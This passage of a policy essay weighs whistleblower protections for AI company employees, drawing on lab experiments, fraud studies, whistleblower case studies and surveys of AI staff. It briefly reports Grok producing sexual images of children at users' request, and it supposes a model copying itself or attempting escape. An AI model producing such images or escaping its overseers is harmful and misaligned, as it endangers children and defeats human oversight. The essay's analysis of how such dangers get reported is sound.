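They were mistaken, though, because employees who kept quiet were no more likely than others to return more than the manager had sent. And few people outside an AI company would want to preserve trust that depends on hiding a danger. More worryingly, employees who had made false reports were less likely to repay their manager's trust, which gives honest managers a reason to be wary.

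The fall in cooperation deserves less weight than the rise in reports. The comparison between anonymity alone and both protections involved only 19 managers, all of whom played without immunity first. Some may have learned from the first eight rounds that trusting employees wasn't worthwhile. The experiment also made the harm and the benefit equal, since the group lost a net 40 points when embezzlement went undetected and a manager who entrusted 20 points created the same amount. At an AI company, a dangerous model could do far more harm than a good working relationship does good.

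### Evidence from real workplaces

Employees do expose serious wrongdoing outside the laboratory. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) covers reported frauds at large American corporations between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of them, more than the SEC, auditors or the media did. Dyck and his colleagues were surprised that any employees spoke up, since 82% of those whose names became public said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

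More people seem to speak up when dismissal would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that workers sent OSHA more complaints about workplace safety when states raised unemployment benefits. This evidence is useful because dismissed workers can get these benefits without having reported anything, so a poor performer gains no protection by inventing a complaint. But the benefits are worth only a few hundred dollars a week, so they would do little to reassure an engineer who stands to lose shares worth a million.

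Some field evidence also points to deterrence. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee found that fraud became less likely at companies that the 2010 law newly exposed to paid whistleblowers. But Dodd-Frank introduced rewards and stronger protection together, and the SEC had the staff and powers to act on tips, so the result can't show what protection alone would do. The federal AI bill offers protection without rewards.

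### Thirty people who reported

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 individual whistleblowers, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases come from 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each one, using interviews and press reports.

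The typical whistleblower among the 30 was in their mid-forties, well educated and in a middle or senior job. At least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Half first reported it inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside. At least 87% had a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money motivated 27%, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them.

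Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of them, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. A law against retaliation therefore seems to remove only one of the main obstacles. So Beri and Baker recommend both a ban on retaliation and a well-staffed AI whistleblower office that accepts anonymous tips. They also want rewards at least as generous as the SEC's, because AI workers may give up very lucrative careers by reporting.

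The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show that any of these measures would produce more reports, though Beri and Baker tried to reduce this problem by looking at colleagues who had kept quiet. The sample also can't show how common weak claims are, because it would leave out an engineer whose frightening test result turned out to be a mistake.

The sample is also small. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. They are not a random sample, because famous cases are more likely to involve people who gave their names and suffered for it.

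### What AI company staff have told researchers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has surveyed employees of leading AI companies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz summarised some of the results:

- Most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy.
- About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.
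- More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

Labenz is not a neutral reporter of these results. He has donated to AIWI, and he says OpenAI removed him from its programme for testing GPT-4 after he took his concerns to the board.

No respondent was confident that the government would act on their concerns, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many people answered, which Ganz and Koch don't report. If ten employees chosen at random all gave that answer, as many as a quarter of their colleagues could still disagree, compared with only about 3% if a hundred did. AIWI also spoke to 170 governance researchers and some company insiders while planning its work, but those conversations were separate from the survey.

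The respondents were volunteers, which matters less for their answers about company policies. People who answer a whistleblower group's questions are presumably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so if they don't know the rules, their colleagues are unlikely to know them better.

The finding that half doubted their own judgement is the most relevant to weak claims. At AI companies, employees who are honestly unsure what a test result means could easily make more baseless reports than employees trying to save their jobs, who are often assumed to be the main source.

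AIWI has since started a second survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says it checks that respondents are genuine partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, which protects respondents but will make it hard to tell whether the answers represent any one company. On the survey's page, AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" but then says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction might deter employees who are worried about being identified.

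Some staff fear retaliation that a ban on dismissal would barely address. One insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". For example, a manager could leave an employee out of meetings or give the interesting projects to somebody else. The federal bill forbids discrimination in the terms of employment, which could cover such treatment, but the employee would struggle to prove that it was retaliation.

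### Reports without protection

Many AI workers already report without legal protection, by talking anonymously to journalists. AIWI found 16 such cases between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said Grok had produced sexual images of children at users' request.

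These cases weaken the argument that employees need protection before they will speak, though they don't reveal how many others stayed silent. Under the present arrangement, an anonymous insider who goes to a newspaper gives the company no chance to fix the problem first, and officials can't easily ask her for the test results. A tester who could safely send the same evidence to a regulator might choose to do that instead.

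Anonymity can also fail. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to identify which employees had seen information that appeared in the press.

AIWI also describes six named whistleblowers from AI and big technology companies. All six tried internal channels first, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 and did not ask the companies for their side, so the list is better evidence of what reports can achieve than of their usual results.

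### Can a company still dismiss a poor performer?

In the Hamburg experiment, protection made poor performers almost impossible to dismiss. Employers kept about 2% of their unproductive employees without protection and nearly 90% with it, because most of the protected ones had filed a report. But this follows from the experiment's rules, which let a report block any dismissal.

The actual laws leave employers much more freedom. A company can dismiss a whistleblower for poor work, harassment, repeated absence or lying about her results. It can close her project and make her redundant. In California, it has to show that it very probably would have done the same without the report, which Pfizer did without a trial.

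Records of poor work from before the report help a company most in defending a dismissal, especially if managers judged colleagues who hadn't reported anything by the same standards. The company can also ask someone outside the team who doesn't know about the report to review the evidence on performance.

Good records can save a company a lot of money when it dismisses an employee. Suppose an engineer who has filed a report earns $557,000 a year and produces work worth $300,000, so keeping her costs the company $257,000 a year. If a retaliation claim would cost $1 million on average, dismissing her is cheaper than keeping her for another year when the chance of a claim is below about 26%. With poor records the chance might be 40%, and the company would keep her or pay her to leave. If good records reduced it to 10%, the company would dismiss her.

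These figures are invented. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't observe which claims are baseless, so it is much harder to establish how often real companies keep poor performers for this reason. In the closest field result, employers changed the size of their workforce less after courts weakened at-will employment. That could mean they were keeping some people they wanted to dismiss, but it doesn't show that those people were bad at their jobs or that any of them had reported anything.

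The worry therefore seems justified for companies that rarely put criticism in writing and then want to dismiss someone quickly. It is a weak objection to the law itself, since a company can deal with most of the problem by managing people properly. The Hamburg results would be a much better guide if a legislature barred companies from dismissing anyone with a report pending.

### What stricter rules would lose

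In a laboratory game, protecting only reports that proved true removed most false reports with almost no downside. But the employees in the game knew for certain whether their employer was guilty, and every investigation got the right answer, whereas a safety tester can't count on either.

Suppose an employee is 60% sure that her company is hiding a dangerous result, and the company will fire her if she reports it. A reasonable-belief rule protects her if her evidence is decent. If the law protected her only when she turned out to be right, she would have a 40% chance of losing her job without a remedy. If that meant losing a year's pay of $557,000, her expected loss would be about $223,000. Many people in her position would keep quiet, even though 60% of their warnings would have been true.

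The rule would work even worse for reports of danger, which are often forecasts. If a tester warns that a model has a one-in-ten chance of helping someone cause a disaster, and no disaster follows, she may still have been right. Proof also takes time. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a German nurse who truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts upheld her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights decided in her favour.

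Fines for false reports would deter some bad ones, but they would also frighten honest employees who aren't sure what they have seen. AIWI's survey suggests that may be half of honest employees. A fine only for statements the employee knew were false would deter few true reports. It would also catch few people, because a poor performer can usually find a real concern to report.

At least ten of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers had a grudge, and all 30 reports succeeded. A law that excluded employees with selfish or hostile motives would have left at least a third of these people unprotected, with no gain in accuracy.

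A law could instead refuse protection for reports made after the company had warned an employee about her work. This would stop people from filing a report to avoid an expected dismissal, but a manager could then strip any worried engineer of protection by criticising her work before she reported. The existing test handles these cases better, because a warning from before the report helps the company in court only if it was genuine.

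Screening reports more carefully would lose fewer true ones than narrowing protection would. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they seldom lead to penalties. If false tips often led to penalties, a company would expect punishment whether or not it obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey. Good screening needs investigators who can test a model themselves, and they are expensive.

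Advice before a report could prevent honest mistakes more easily. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets employees ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information or where they work. Beri and Baker suggest that a government whistleblower office could also tell people whether they have reasonable cause. An analyst who mistook a routine backup for a model copying itself might then learn of the error before accusing anyone, while one who had found a real escape attempt would have a much stronger report to take to her manager or the Attorney General.
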